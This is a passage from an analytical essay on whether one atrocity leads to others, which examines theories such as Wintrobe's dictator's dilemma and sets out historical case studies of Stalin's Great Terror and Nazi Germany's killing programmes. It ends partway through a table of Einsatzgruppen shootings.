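# Does one atrocity lead to others? Repression by actors who control transformative technology

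## The claim that one atrocity leads to others

Some rulers, armies and militias that commit an atrocity go on to commit others. One common explanation is that the first atrocity causes the later ones, because an actor that has killed on a large scale grows suspicious, turns its police and soldiers on its own people, and begins to see enemies where there are none. Many political scientists instead think that leaders use mass violence for a purpose and then stop. Actors that commit repeated atrocities may also have been the violent ones from the start, in which case the first atrocity was an early sign of this rather than the cause of the later ones.

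### Terms, and how to count

An atrocity is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians or prisoners. Mass killing is the form that researchers count most often. The Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing*, a list the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum updates every year, includes a country once armed groups there have deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group within a year. The episode ends when killings of that group stay at fewer than 100 a year for three years in a row.

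Genocide and politicide are narrower terms. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, defined them as sustained policies, by a government or by one side in a civil war, that aim to destroy a group in whole or in part. In a genocide the killers choose victims mainly by communal identity, and in a politicide mainly by political opposition. She classed Iraq's Anfal campaign of the late 1980s as a politicide because the army targeted rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while other Kurds held posts in the bureaucracy and the ruling Baath Party. Her definition sets no minimum death toll, so it covers the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran, which would fall short of the museum's threshold.

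Repression is the wider practice: coercion by an authority against people under its rule, from surveillance and arrest up to killing.

How much repetition a researcher can find depends on the counting rules. Harff listed 37 genocides and politicides that began between 1955 and 2001 in 27 countries, nine of which appear more than once. But Guatemala appears only once, for an episode that lasted from 1978 to 1996 and included many separate massacres. The Early Warning Project would count two new mass killings if an army attacked two different groups in the same war.

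Uganda appears twice on Harff's list, but with different perpetrators. Idi Amin's genocide ended with his overthrow in April 1979, and late the next year Milton Obote's government began encouraging reprisals against ethnic groups that it regarded as loyal to Amin. The claim is about actors, and neither ruler's record shows that his own first atrocity led to another. The two episodes are therefore better evidence about revenge than about how committing an atrocity affects the perpetrator.

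### Three routes from one atrocity to the next

The most familiar route from one atrocity to others is paranoia. Someone who has killed thousands of people has reason to expect revenge from the victims' relatives and allies. He also has accomplices, who know what he did and have learned how to do it. Svolik (2012) distinguished two threats to a dictator, one from the masses he rules over and one from the elites he rules with, and an atrocity can make both worse. Fear of the elites leads to purges, in which the ruler removes, imprisons or kills members of his own organisation.

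"Paranoia" is slightly misleading here, because the fear may be accurate. Leader Maynard (2022) points out in *Ideology and Mass Killing* that Guatemala's military regime answered a guerrilla insurgency by massacring Maya communities, and that many Maya then joined the guerrillas and so became real enemies of the army.

A ruler can turn to internal repression without fearing anyone. Carrying out an atrocity requires a security apparatus of police, intelligence services, soldiers and perhaps militias. Afterward these forces are still employed and still have their files and prisons, and using them again is easier than building something new. Harff reports an argument from earlier scholars, which she calls habituation, that successful violence leaves behind agencies and a disposition to rely on them in the next conflict. A ruler whose campaign ended in defeat might well learn the opposite lesson.

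An actor may also have invented enemies, people it treats as a threat without evidence of hostile acts or plans. Harff's example is the Cham, a Muslim minority in Cambodia whom the Khmer Rouge singled out although they posed no obvious threat. One atrocity might lead an actor to invent more enemies. A ruler who justified a massacre as self-defence has an interest in claiming that the danger continues, and officers who are promoted for uncovering plots have a reason to keep reporting them, even if the plots are not real.

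Leader Maynard gives less weight to cynicism. He argues that "security hardliners" drive mass killing. They see civilians as threats, believe them guilty of serious crimes, and think there is no real alternative to violence, so they consider the killing both useful and defensible. If he is right, this weakens the claim that the first atrocity changes the actor. Leaders who held such ideas before they killed anyone had already invented their enemies, and that invention was a cause of the first atrocity. Supporting the claim would require evidence that leaders suspected more people afterwards, and that they did so because of the killing.

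### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe developed the best-known theory of the paranoia route in his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). In the second chapter, "The Dictator's Dilemma", he starts from the premise that a dictator can take almost anything from his subjects but cannot find out what they think of him. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen.

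Wintrobe argued that subjects who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him, so the disloyal sound just like the loyal. As penalties get harsher, the ruler learns less from praise and knows less about who supports him, which gives him more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator's grounds for fear grow with his power. Paying people for their support does not solve the problem, because their loyalty is just as hard to judge.

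The dilemma leads to repeated atrocity only if the ruler responds to his insecurity with more repression, and it does not imply that he will. If he does, he learns still less, feels still less safe, and represses again.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested the logic by turning it into a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither side knows whether the ruler is popular. Call the chance that he is *p*. A popular ruler always hears public support. An unpopular one hears it with probability *q*, which rises with the regime's repressiveness because more people hide their views. After hearing support, both sides put the chance that he is popular at

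$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

If *p* is 40%, cheering crowds raise the estimate to 87% under light repression (*q* = 0.1), but only to 43% under heavy repression (*q* = 0.9).

So far this is Wintrobe's point. But repressiveness also has a direct effect that works the other way. A regime with large security forces can mobilise them cheaply, and in the model a ruler who mobilises always survives. He falls only if he is unpopular, the opposition challenges him and he has not mobilised. When he hears support, what happens next depends on how repressive the regime is:

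- In the least repressive regimes the opposition believes the cheers and stays at home, so the ruler has no dilemma.
- At moderate levels, provided the ruler was not very likely to be popular in the first place, he gambles that the support is genuine and the opposition gambles that it is not. Gehlbach and colleagues put Nicolae Ceaușescu here. He stepped out to address a Bucharest crowd in late 1989, met jeers, and was dead within four days.
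- In the most repressive regimes the ruler mobilises every time, against a challenge that may not exist.

The most repressive ruler is therefore not likely to fall, and in that sense Wintrobe's conclusion that he is insecure does not hold in general. But the ruler's behaviour looks very much like the paranoia that the claim describes. Even without delusions, he acts against a threat before knowing whether it exists, because he loses little by acting and waiting is dangerous.

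This still does not show that one atrocity leads to others. The repression in the game is mobilising the police, which is far less severe than mass murder. The game also runs only once, so one crackdown cannot make another more likely. And Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler can also ease the dilemma by holding partly competitive elections, which reveal some of the discontent and, if he wins, discourage challengers.

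### Rival explanations and what they predict

Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *The Prince* that one atrocity leads to others in some cases but not in all. Agathocles had the senators and the richest citizens of Syracuse killed in one morning, took power, and held it for a long time without conspiracies against him. Machiavelli thought Agathocles survived because he committed his cruelties all at once and did not persist in them. A usurper who starts with a few cruelties and lets them multiply, Machiavelli wrote, has to "keep the knife in his hand", since his subjects can never feel safe with him and he can never rely on them. The distinction is shrewd, but it becomes circular if a reader decides that cruelty was "properly used" only after seeing that it stopped.

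The modern version of the Agathocles story is the view that mass killing is a tool. Leader Maynard calls people who hold this view rationalists. They argue that governments kill civilians to keep power, win wars or gain wealth, and that circumstances explain when killing serves those ends. Sri Lanka fits this view well. In 1989 a Marxist movement, the JVP, came close to military victory, and in July a desperate government let the military act as it saw fit. By Harff's figures, death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people, mostly young men and women from the poor rural areas that supported the movement. By January 1990 the JVP's leadership was gone and its supporters were too frightened to act, and the killings stopped.

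How soon a ruler stops repressing depends on what he wants. Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, contrasted a "tin-pot" dictator, who wants to stay in office while spending as little as possible and enjoy its luxuries, with a "totalitarian" one, who wants as much power over the population as he can get. The tin-pot dictator has a point at which he has repressed enough, but it is much less clear that the totalitarian does.

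Even if nobody ever became more violent, past killers would repeat more often than other people because of a selection effect: most of the violent actors are already among them. The trait that makes them violent might be a leader's suspicious character. The political scientist Robert Tucker begins his essay *The Dictator and Totalitarianism* by complaining that theorists of totalitarianism had hardly studied the dictator as a personality type. The trait might also be a doctrine. Harff notes that Khmer Rouge ideology explicitly identified the movement's future victims. Lasting circumstances can have a similar effect and are hard to separate from character. Of Harff's 37 episodes, 36 came during or just after a war, revolution or collapse of government, and a country stuck in such a crisis may see repeated killing whoever is in charge.

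The escalation effect, strictly defined, is the increase in the chance of further atrocities that the first one causes. Evidence for it is easy to confuse with evidence for the other views. Harff cites the genocide scholar Helen Fein, who observed that perpetrators often reoffend because elites and security forces become habituated to mass killing and because they rarely destroy the targeted group entirely. Only habituation is a change in the actor. Even without such a change, an actor that uses violence as a tool would attack the survivors if it had not yet achieved its aim.

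| Explanation | Who comes next | When the killing stops | What a new leader changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence as a tool | Whoever still stands in the way of the aim | When the actor reaches the aim or the cost gets too high | Little, unless the newcomer wants something else |
| Selection effect | Groups the actor was already inclined to attack | When the actor loses power or opportunity | A lot if the leader was the violent one, little if the whole organisation was |
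| Escalation effect | People outside the original conflict, including the actor's own followers | Not at success, but when someone stops the actor or breaks up the apparatus | A lot if the change was in the leader's mind, little if it was in the security forces |

The last column is of limited help, because if killing ends when a dictator dies, we still can't tell whether he was cruel all along or became so. The choice of victims is better evidence, especially when a leader's writings and orders from before the first atrocity survive for comparison. The tool view is hard to test because an observer can nearly always think of an aim after the fact, but killings that plainly damage the killer's own security ought to count against it.

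Transformative technology, meaning technology that changes who can coerce whom on a large scale, could also affect when killing stops. Outside force has ended some mass killings. Leader Maynard cites Cambodia in 1979, where mass killing encouraged a foreign intervention that was disastrous for the Khmer Rouge. But a transformative technology might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every rival, and nobody could then intervene. The harm from losing outside intervention would be serious but limited if atrocities stop by themselves once they have served their purpose, but it could be close to permanent if they stop only when somebody stops them. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that people who gained power through advanced AI would probably use it to entrench themselves, so any harm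 they did could last a very long time.

### Why the famous cases are not enough

Stalin, Hitler and Pol Pot come to mind first because they killed so many people, from so many groups. A ruler who ordered one massacre and then stopped is much less likely to become well known. Most of the notorious cases will therefore involve escalation, regardless of how often one atrocity actually leads to others.

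Harff addressed a version of this problem in her study of the causes of genocide by comparing the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide with more than 90 that did not. A study of repetition would need to compare actors who committed further atrocities with actors who committed one and then stopped. Eighteen countries appear only once on her list, but that overstates how many actors chose to stop. Cambodia is one of the 18, and the Khmer Rouge had lost power there.

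Two of the seven cases considered below were chosen because the violence narrowed or stopped while the actor stayed in power. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in 1945 and used none in the next four years, when it alone had them. In Indonesia, the massacres of 1965–66 killed between half a million and a million people. No spiral of purges followed, although Suharto's forces killed on a large scale again in East Timor. The other five cases are Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge, the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang, and, counted as one case, Myanmar's army and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. We cannot estimate from seven cases how often one atrocity leads to another, but we can examine the order of events, and in particular whether the suspicion came before or after the first killings.

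## The Soviet Union under Stalin: from the peasants to the party

Joseph Stalin ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in March 1953, and his police turned on one group after another. They deported better-off peasants from 1930, shot former prisoners, ethnic minorities and Communist officials in 1937–38, deported whole nationalities from their homelands during the Second World War, and tortured Jewish doctors in the last months of his rule. At first sight, no case better fits the claim that one atrocity leads to others. The case is also unusually well documented, because historians gained access to many of the police and party archives in the early 1990s. They can now see who chose the victims and who ordered each campaign to begin and stop.

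### Peasants, 1930–33

In late 1929 Stalin began forcing the peasantry into collective farms. He expected resistance from the kulaks, as the Bolsheviks called peasants who had more land or livestock than their neighbours or who hired labour. On 30 January 1930 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, ordered the destruction of the kulaks "as a class". In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, the economists Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) piece the plan together from archival records. The political police, then called the OGPU, were to execute or imprison 60,000 of the most dangerous kulaks and deport about 150,000 more households to remote regions. By May the OGPU had shot about 18,000 people and imprisoned 47,000, and by the end of 1932 the campaign had uprooted more than half a million families.

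There is ample evidence that the Bolsheviks were violent from the start. A decree of September 1918, for example, ordered the arrest of leading Socialist Revolutionaries and Mensheviks, members of two rival socialist parties. But in 1930 the party leadership still tried to limit the violence. It refused when the Urals and other regions asked for higher quotas, and it complained when local officials seized the property of peasants who were not rich enough to count as kulaks. The OGPU checked tax papers when families said they belonged to the poorer groups. In 1937 the same leadership invited requests for higher quotas. Relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest a month, and officials met them with indifference.

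The famine of 1932–33 followed from collectivisation. The state kept taking grain from villages that had too little to eat, and at least five million people died, mainly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. Stalin accused the peasants of hiding grain and sabotaging deliveries. In January 1933 he ordered the police to stop hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus, claiming that enemies of Soviet power had organised their flight. The requisitions and the blockade were deliberate, but historians still disagree about whether he meant people to starve, so the famine is a less certain example of an atrocity than the shootings.

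During the famine the government also introduced internal passports, partly to keep peasants out of the cities. Gregory and colleagues report that by the end of the decade 50 million people carried these passports, which recorded the holder's class background and nationality. The police later used this information to find victims.

The campaigns had also created a large population that the leadership had reason to fear. Camp sentences from the early 1930s were running out, and deported peasants were escaping from their settlements. Nikolai Yezhov headed the NKVD, which had absorbed the OGPU in 1934. In April 1937 he wrote to Stalin that camps and prisons were releasing more than 60,000 people a month and that his officers found jobs for at most 7,000 of them. Jansen and Petrov's (2002) study of Yezhov, *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, quotes his proposal that prisoners who had not reformed serve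 up to three more years. Less than three months later, Stalin ordered regional officials to shoot the most hostile of the kulaks and criminals who had returned home.

The victims of the first campaign thus became the threat that justified the next one, and they seemed threatening largely because of what the state had done to them. This is the strongest sign of an escalation effect in the Soviet record, but it is not conclusive. Stalin had set out to get rid of the kulaks in 1930, and by 1937 he could see that deportation had failed to do so. A ruler who used violence purely as a tool might also have tried again with harsher methods.

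### How Order No. 00447 worked

Most of the killing in the Great Terror of 1937–38 took place in "mass operations", which the NKVD planned much as other ministries planned grain or steel production. The largest began on 2 July 1937, when the Politburo gave regional party and police chiefs five days to report how many returned kulaks and criminals they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, put forward 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for shooting. Yezhov adjusted the regional figures and put them in Order No. 00447, which he presented on 30 July and the Politburo confirmed the next day.

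The order widened the target to include priests, members of the old rival parties, and veterans of the White armies that had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war. It sorted them into two categories. The police were to shoot the first, the "most hostile", and imprison the second, the "less active though also hostile", in a camp or prison for eight to ten years, according to the English text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions*. Each region received a quota for both categories, and the quotas added up to 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Of the planned executions, 10,000 were for people already in the labour camps, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*.

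To fill a quota, local officers began with the political police's card files on suspects, as Khlevniuk's biography *Stalin* describes. They arrested people from the files and interrogated them, usually under torture, about their accomplices. Each case then went to a troika, a tribunal that was normally made up of the regional NKVD chief, the regional party secretary and the prosecutor. An officer from Tyumen in western Siberia later testified that he presented 50 to 60 cases to the troika in an hour. Executioners shot the condemned in secret, and officials told families that their relatives had been sentenced to prison.

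The interrogations kept giving the police new suspects. Gregory and colleagues cite a man in Novosibirsk whose confession named five further conspirators and two witnesses. If each of the five named five more, the next round would produce 25 suspects and the round after that 125. An officer who ignored the names risked being accused of protecting enemies, so it was safer to arrest them and ask Moscow for a bigger quota.

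Yezhov encouraged such requests, telling the new police chief in Smolensk "better too far than not far enough". Jansen and Petrov give figures for several regions. Western Siberia had proposed shooting 10,924 people, received a quota of 5,000, and had condemned almost 14,000 by early October. One of its officers recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when they learned that they ranked second in the country. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 to be shot, which Stalin raised to 8,000. By 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the province's police chief asked Yezhov to approve the last 50, who were over his latest quota.

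The archives record how far the operation outgrew the plan:

| | To be shot | To be imprisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 30 July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases approved only within the NKVD | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| All approved quotas | 356,105 | 397,210 |
| Sentences by November 1938 | 386,798 | 380,599 |

According to Gregory and colleagues, the troikas passed about 30,000 more death sentences than the approved quotas allowed, or roughly 8% of the total. This is the part of the killing that looks like local zeal outside Moscow's control. Other increases were approved only within the NKVD, and Gregory and colleagues cannot tell whether Yezhov or regional offices approved them. Jansen and Petrov think Yezhov did, most likely on Stalin's spoken instructions or notes.

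### Minorities and party members

Alongside Order No. 00447, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns, Greeks and others whom it regarded as likely spies for neighbouring states. These operations had no quotas. Regional police chiefs and prosecutors compiled lists of the accused, bound them into albums, and sent them to Moscow, where Yezhov and the chief prosecutor or their deputies approved the sentences. The Polish operation was the largest. Its pretext was a supposed spy ring, the Polish Military Organisation, which had been a real underground group around the time of the First World War but no longer existed. The NKVD arrested almost 144,000 people in this operation and condemned more than 111,000 of them to death. In autumn 1937 it also deported about 172,000 Koreans from the Far East to Central Asia, in case they spied for Japan.

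The attack on the party had begun earlier, with the first show trial of Stalin's former opponents in August 1936. It spread to officials who had never opposed him. Of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, the police arrested and shot 98. Robert Eikhe, the party chief of Western Siberia, sat on the first troika of the 1937 campaign and later became a victim himself. The NKVD chief in Belorussia complained that Yezhov kept sending him quotas for old communists when "there are no more left".

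An escalation effect predicts a purge of this kind, since Stalin's own followers were not targets in the original conflict with the peasantry. But party members made up fewer than one in ten of the people repressed in 1937 and 1938. Ordinary people, many of them peasants, remained the main victims throughout. *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (Khlevniuk 2015) puts the toll from October 1936 to November 1938 at 1.7 million arrests and 740,000 death sentences.

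The purge of the army is the hardest part to explain as a calculated use of violence. Stalin had his most qualified officers shot while he was raising defence spending for a war he expected soon. Whitewood (2015), in *Subversion in the Red Army and the Military Purge of 1937-38*, argues that the leadership had long thought the army vulnerable to subversion. But in earlier years, Stalin had usually leaned towards restraint when he believed he faced a military plot. If so, he had become more willing to kill over a suspicion the leadership had long held.

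### Killing people who are probably innocent

Stalin knew that many of the accused were innocent. On 2 June 1937 he told military leaders that citizens had a duty to report any failings they noticed, and that even reports that were only 5% true would be useful. In July, Yezhov warned his regional chiefs that they would inevitably destroy some innocent people. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that even a sane ruler will knowingly kill loyal people if he wants to keep power and has poor information about his enemies.

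The 2007 version of their paper sets out the mathematics. A share *α* of the population are real enemies, and the rest, whom the model calls "passives", will leave the ruler alone. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a share *θ* of the population, so a ruler with a firm grip on the army and police has a high *θ*. The secret police label each person an enemy or a passive, and each label is correct with probability *ρ*, which is above one half. Among the people with the label "enemy", the share who really are enemies is

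$$s=\frac{\rho\alpha}{\rho\alpha+(1-\rho)(1-\alpha)}$$

If *α* is no higher than *θ*, the ruler has no reason to kill anyone. If it is higher, he eliminates people labelled as enemies, by execution or imprisonment, until the share of real enemies among those left falls to *θ*. Eliminating a fraction *m* of the population removes *sm* real enemies, so he needs

$$\frac{\alpha-sm}{1-m}=\theta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m=\frac{\alpha-\theta}{s-\theta}$$

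When the police make more mistakes, *s* falls. Each elimination is then less likely to remove an enemy, and the ruler has to order more of them. Take an invented population of 10,000 with 500 real enemies, under a ruler who is safe once enemies are no more than 4% of those who remain:

| Correct labels | People eliminated | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 104 | 0 |
| 99% | 125 | 20 |
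| 90% | 355 | 241 |
| 80% | 747 | 617 |
| 70% | 1,441 | 1,284 |

Loyal people outnumber enemies nineteen to one in this example, so even police who judge nine people in ten correctly will put more loyal people than enemies on the list.

Gregory and colleagues use the model to explain why 1937 was so much worse than 1930. The police could recognise a kulak by his land and animals. Order No. 00447, by contrast, named vague groups such as "anti-Soviet elements", and the NKVD's half a million informants supplied more but not better information. The model predicts that police with poor information will convict a larger share of the people they arrest. About a third of those arrested in 1930 went to prison or were shot, compared with 85% in 1937.

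The national operations fit less well. Gregory and colleagues argue that the police had excellent information in these operations because passports recorded nationality, which made wrong labels almost impossible. Yet Jansen and Petrov report that only a little over a third of the people condemned in the German operation were German, and Gregory and colleagues themselves mention that in the Perm region only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in it were. Even when the police had a person's nationality right, they could not tell from it whether that person was a spy.

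The paper accepts Stalin's own definition of an enemy, while conceding that few of his victims posed even a future threat. This makes the model hard to refute, because if *α* is whatever number of enemies Stalin believed he had, almost any number of killings can be rational. The paper is also unclear about *θ*, because it describes Stalin in 1937 both as more secure than in 1930 and as highly insecure. Since it covers three campaigns under one ruler, it can show at most that the events are consistent with the model, as it acknowledges in its conclusion.

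The model treats each campaign separately, which is its main limit for the question of repetition. Gregory and colleagues note that killing might frighten potential enemies into silence or make new ones, but they leave both possibilities out. Yet in their account of 1937, the peasants deported in the early 1930s are "embittered beyond redemption", which means that the first campaign raised *α*. Even a modest rise matters. In the invented population above, with police who are right 90% of the time, an increase from 500 enemies to 600 raises the number eliminated from 355 to 616. Confessions under torture would also lower *ρ*, because they fill the files with false names. A model in which repression raised *α* and lowered *ρ* would produce escalation without any change in the ruler's character, although the Soviet figures cannot show how large either effect was.

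### Why in 1937?

Oleg Khlevniuk, a Russian historian of the Stalin period, thinks Stalin was preparing for war. The phrase "fifth column" dates from October 1936, when four columns of rebel troops were approaching Madrid and the Spanish general Emilio Mola claimed to have a fifth inside the city. Stalin, who was supporting the Republican government against the rebels, blamed its defeats on traitors and demanded purges of its army headquarters. Khlevniuk's biography shows Stalin applying the same idea at home. He told his military council that plotters in the Red Army "wanted to turn the USSR into another Spain", and he deported the Koreans soon after Japan invaded China. Decades later, his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov insisted that the Soviet Union had no fifth column in the war because of the repression of 1937.

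On this account the danger came from Germany and Japan, and Stalin's treatment of the peasants in 1930 did not cause it. But Khlevniuk also lists the people who the leadership thought would join an invader: kulaks, peasants who had been hungry for years, the clergy, and former opponents who wanted revenge for their humiliation. Stalin had already harmed most of them. His earlier violence therefore helps to explain why there were so many people for him to fear when the foreign threat led him to attack them in 1937.

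The American historian J. Arch Getty puts more weight on a struggle between Moscow and the regions. A new constitution in 1936 restored the vote to former kulaks and other outcasts, and Getty argues that Stalin planned elections with several candidates to weaken regional party secretaries who had grown too powerful. In his account, the secretaries felt threatened and pushed Stalin into mass killing to protect themselves and remove potential opponents. Khlevniuk rejects this, finding no evidence that Stalin meant to allow real competition or that the secretaries could dictate terms to him. Almost all of the secretaries also died in the terror, which counts against Getty's account.

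Getty's evidence is stronger on the elections themselves. Regional leaders warned in June 1937 that enemies were preparing for the elections, and Jansen and Petrov point out that under Yezhov's four-month timetable the operation would have ended just before the vote on 12 December. In October the leadership dropped the plan for rival candidates anyway. Stalin later said that the repression had helped the elections to go well. All of this is compatible with Stalin being in charge and sharing the secretaries' worries.

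The British historian James Harris argues in *The Great Fear* (2016) that Stalin's picture of the danger was so wrong because the intelligence system magnified threats. Soviet agents abroad expected the capitalist powers to be conspiring against the Soviet Union, and reported what they expected to find. At home, interrogators forced suspects to confirm the conspiracies, and the leadership then read the confessions as evidence. Stalin took part himself, writing on one interrogation record: "Beat Unshlikht for not naming the Polish agents for each region."

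Harris and Khlevniuk agree about the fear of war, and their explanations work better together than either does alone. Khlevniuk's explains the timing and Moscow's control. Harris's comes closer to the claim that one atrocity leads to others, because in his account violence produced false information that seemed to justify more violence. This resembles Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, except that Wintrobe's frightened subjects hide their hostility, while prisoners under torture confessed to hostility they did not feel.

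It is less certain whether Stalin himself had changed. Arkady Rozengolts, the commissar for foreign trade, described him as "suspicious to the point of insanity" and said that he used to sign papers calmly but now flew into rages. Rozengolts knew him well, but the statement comes from his NKVD case file, so he may not have spoken freely. Stalin's speeches of 1937 are better evidence. In October he told a Kremlin reception for prize-winning miners and metalworkers that some of them might be working for foreign intelligence. But most of the groups in Order No. 00447 had been on the police's lists for years. For them, the main change was in the punishment, from exile or a camp sentence to execution, which looks more like habituation than like Stalin inventing new enemies. Habituation explains the repression of loyal party officials and minorities less well.

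### The halt of 1938, and what came after

On 17 November 1938 a single decree ended the mass operations and abolished the troikas. The fact that a decree was enough suggests that the terror was not a runaway process in which each wave of confessions forced the next wave of arrests. Khlevniuk's biography concludes that the arrests could in theory have continued until nobody was left to arrest, and that they did not because Stalin could "close the spigot" whenever he wanted. Police chiefs did compete, and confessions did lead to more arrests, but both depended on permissions that Stalin had given and could withdraw.

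Repression could still have spiralled if each new batch of confessions persuaded Stalin to continue. Some evidence supports this. The operation was meant to last four months, but he let it run for fifteen. In January 1938, when it should have been over, he complained to Yezhov that the police had not fully uncovered the Socialist Revolutionaries, and asked what they had done about Iranians in Azerbaijan. But he stopped the operation ten months later, which he would not have done if his fear had only grown. Repression had not risen steadily before 1937 either. Khlevniuk notes that it eased in 1934 and 1935, when Stalin was relying on economic incentives and seeking an alliance with the Western democracies.

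The historians Bordyugov and Junge, whose conclusions eesti.ca reports, say that the question of why Stalin stopped when he did "remains open". They suspect that a system working at such intensity could pursue only a few urgent tasks and that the leadership wanted to plan further ahead. Stalin blamed Yezhov, who was shot in 1940, and put Lavrenty Beria in charge of the NKVD.

Large atrocities continued, though the troikas did not return on that scale. In spring 1940 the Politburo had the NKVD shoot about 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners, most of whom the Soviet Union had captured when it occupied eastern Poland. After Germany invaded in 1941, Beria's NKVD deported the Volga Germans as potential collaborators. In 1943 and 1944 it deported the Karachai, Kalmyks, Chechens, Ingush, Balkars and Crimean Tatars, accusing them of having helped the Germans. Well over 100,000 of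 the deportees died within a few years.

These deportations relied on methods the police had developed since 1930. The police identified victims from passports and registers, and sent many of them to the "special settlements" set up for the kulaks. The Korean deportation of 1937 had shown that the NKVD could move an entire nationality within weeks. Beria planned to remove 300,000 Chechens in three days and another 150,000 in the next four. To avoid raising suspicion, he spread a story that the troops had come for manoeuvres.

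The Chechen case also shows that some of the enemies were real. Jansen and Petrov count 98 armed raids by Chechen and Ingush insurgents between February and December 1938, while the mass operations were under way, and cite a report that thousands had joined guerrilla groups. Repression may well have pushed some of them to join, much as massacres later drove Maya villagers towards the guerrillas in Guatemala. But the 1944 deportation took everyone, including children and the families of Red Army soldiers.

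Stalin's last campaign was not a response to a rebellion. On 13 January 1953 the newspaper *Pravda* accused a group of Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering two Soviet leaders through deliberate medical mistreatment and planning to kill several military commanders for American and British intelligence. The accusation grew out of an anti-Jewish campaign that Stalin had pursued since the late 1940s, during which a court had sentenced leading members of a wartime Jewish committee to death. Stalin pressed the interrogators to beat the doctors, and his security service obtained confessions by the methods it had used in 1937. He died on 5 March, and his successors freed the surviving doctors within a month, so it is impossible to know whether a larger purge would have followed.

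The Doctors' Plot is the hardest of the campaigns to describe as a tool for keeping power. Stalin had no organised rivals left, and the accused had no following. The arrests also put him in danger, because his own physician and several other senior Kremlin doctors were in prison on his orders when he collapsed from a stroke on 1 March.

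## Nazi Germany: how the categories of victims widened

Nazi Germany began its first secret programme of mass murder in 1939, against disabled people in its own hospitals. Two years later its police were shooting Jews by the thousand in the occupied Soviet Union, and in 1942 it was gassing them in camps it had built for the purpose. By 1945 it had murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. Adolf Hitler, unlike Stalin, rarely purged his own party. A regime can therefore keep adding groups of victims without purging its followers.

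### Killing patients, 1939–41

The Nazis had regarded disabled people as a burden on the German race long before they killed any. In July 1933, six months after Hitler took power, his government passed a compulsory sterilisation law. The historian Ian Kershaw points out in *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) that the German Doctors' Association had proposed voluntary sterilisation only weeks before the takeover.

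According to JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy organisation, the killing began after a German couple asked Hitler in 1939 to allow a "mercy death" for their disabled baby. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* says that Philipp Bouhler, who ran Hitler's private chancellery, and Karl Brandt, Hitler's doctor, then organised a scheme under which doctors and midwives had to report disabled infants. Officials urged parents to send these children to special clinics, where staff killed them by starvation or overdose. At least 10,000 children died this way during the war. The first victims were infants and toddlers, but the clinics later killed teenagers too.

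The programme for adults took its name, T4, from its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. Hitler signed a secret note protecting the staff from prosecution and backdated it to 1 September 1939, the day the war began. T4 sent hospitals a questionnaire that looked like a statistical survey, and teams of three doctors used the answers to decide who would die. From January 1940, buses and trains took the victims to six killing centres, where staff gassed them with bottled carbon monoxide in rooms disguised as showers. Each family received an urn filled from a common pile of ashes and a death certificate with an invented cause and date. By August 1941, T4's staff had counted 70,273 dead.

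The reasons for killing became looser as the killing spread. In Pomerania, West Prussia and occupied Poland, units of the police and the SS, the Nazi party's own armed force, had murdered about 30,000 patients by autumn 1941 to make room for ethnic German settlers. The museum judges that ideology mattered less there than material needs. *T4 Medical Killing Program* recounts that early in 1941 Bouhler also agreed to lend T4's staff and gas chambers to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who wanted to get rid of "excess" concentration camp prisoners. Doctors picked out the sick, the old and those unfit for work, and at least 15,000 prisoners died.

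Officials had justified T4 as a way to improve the German race, but that argument hardly applied to Polish patients or physically exhausted prisoners. Officials with quite different problems had seen that killing was an option. This is habituation as Harff described it, although the change was in how institutions worked, and their staff need not have changed much as people.

### Summer 1941: from men to women and children

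When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, four SS and police task forces, the Einsatzgruppen, followed the army to kill Jews and Communists. Karl Jäger, who commanded one of their units in Lithuania, kept a list of its shootings by date and place. Tejeda Barros (2025), in *The Jäger Report*, counts 137,448 victims in the list, which ends on 29 November 1941. All but 2,056 of them were Jews.

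The first three rows below show her totals for the first five weeks. The later rows each cover a single massacre and come from the translations in the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *The Jager Report* and The Holocaust History Project's *The Jaeger Report*.

| Date in 1941 | Jewish men | Jewish women | Jewish children | Women and children as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 July | 2,930 | 47 | 0 | 2% |
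| 7–28 July | 628 | 72 | 0 | 10% |
| 29 July–8 August | 2,632 | 368 | 0 | 12% |
| 19 August, Ukmergė | 298 | 255 | 88 | 54% |
| 23 August, Panevėžys | 1,312 | 4,602 | 1,609 | 83% |
| 4 October, Kaunas | 315 | 712 | 818 | 83% |

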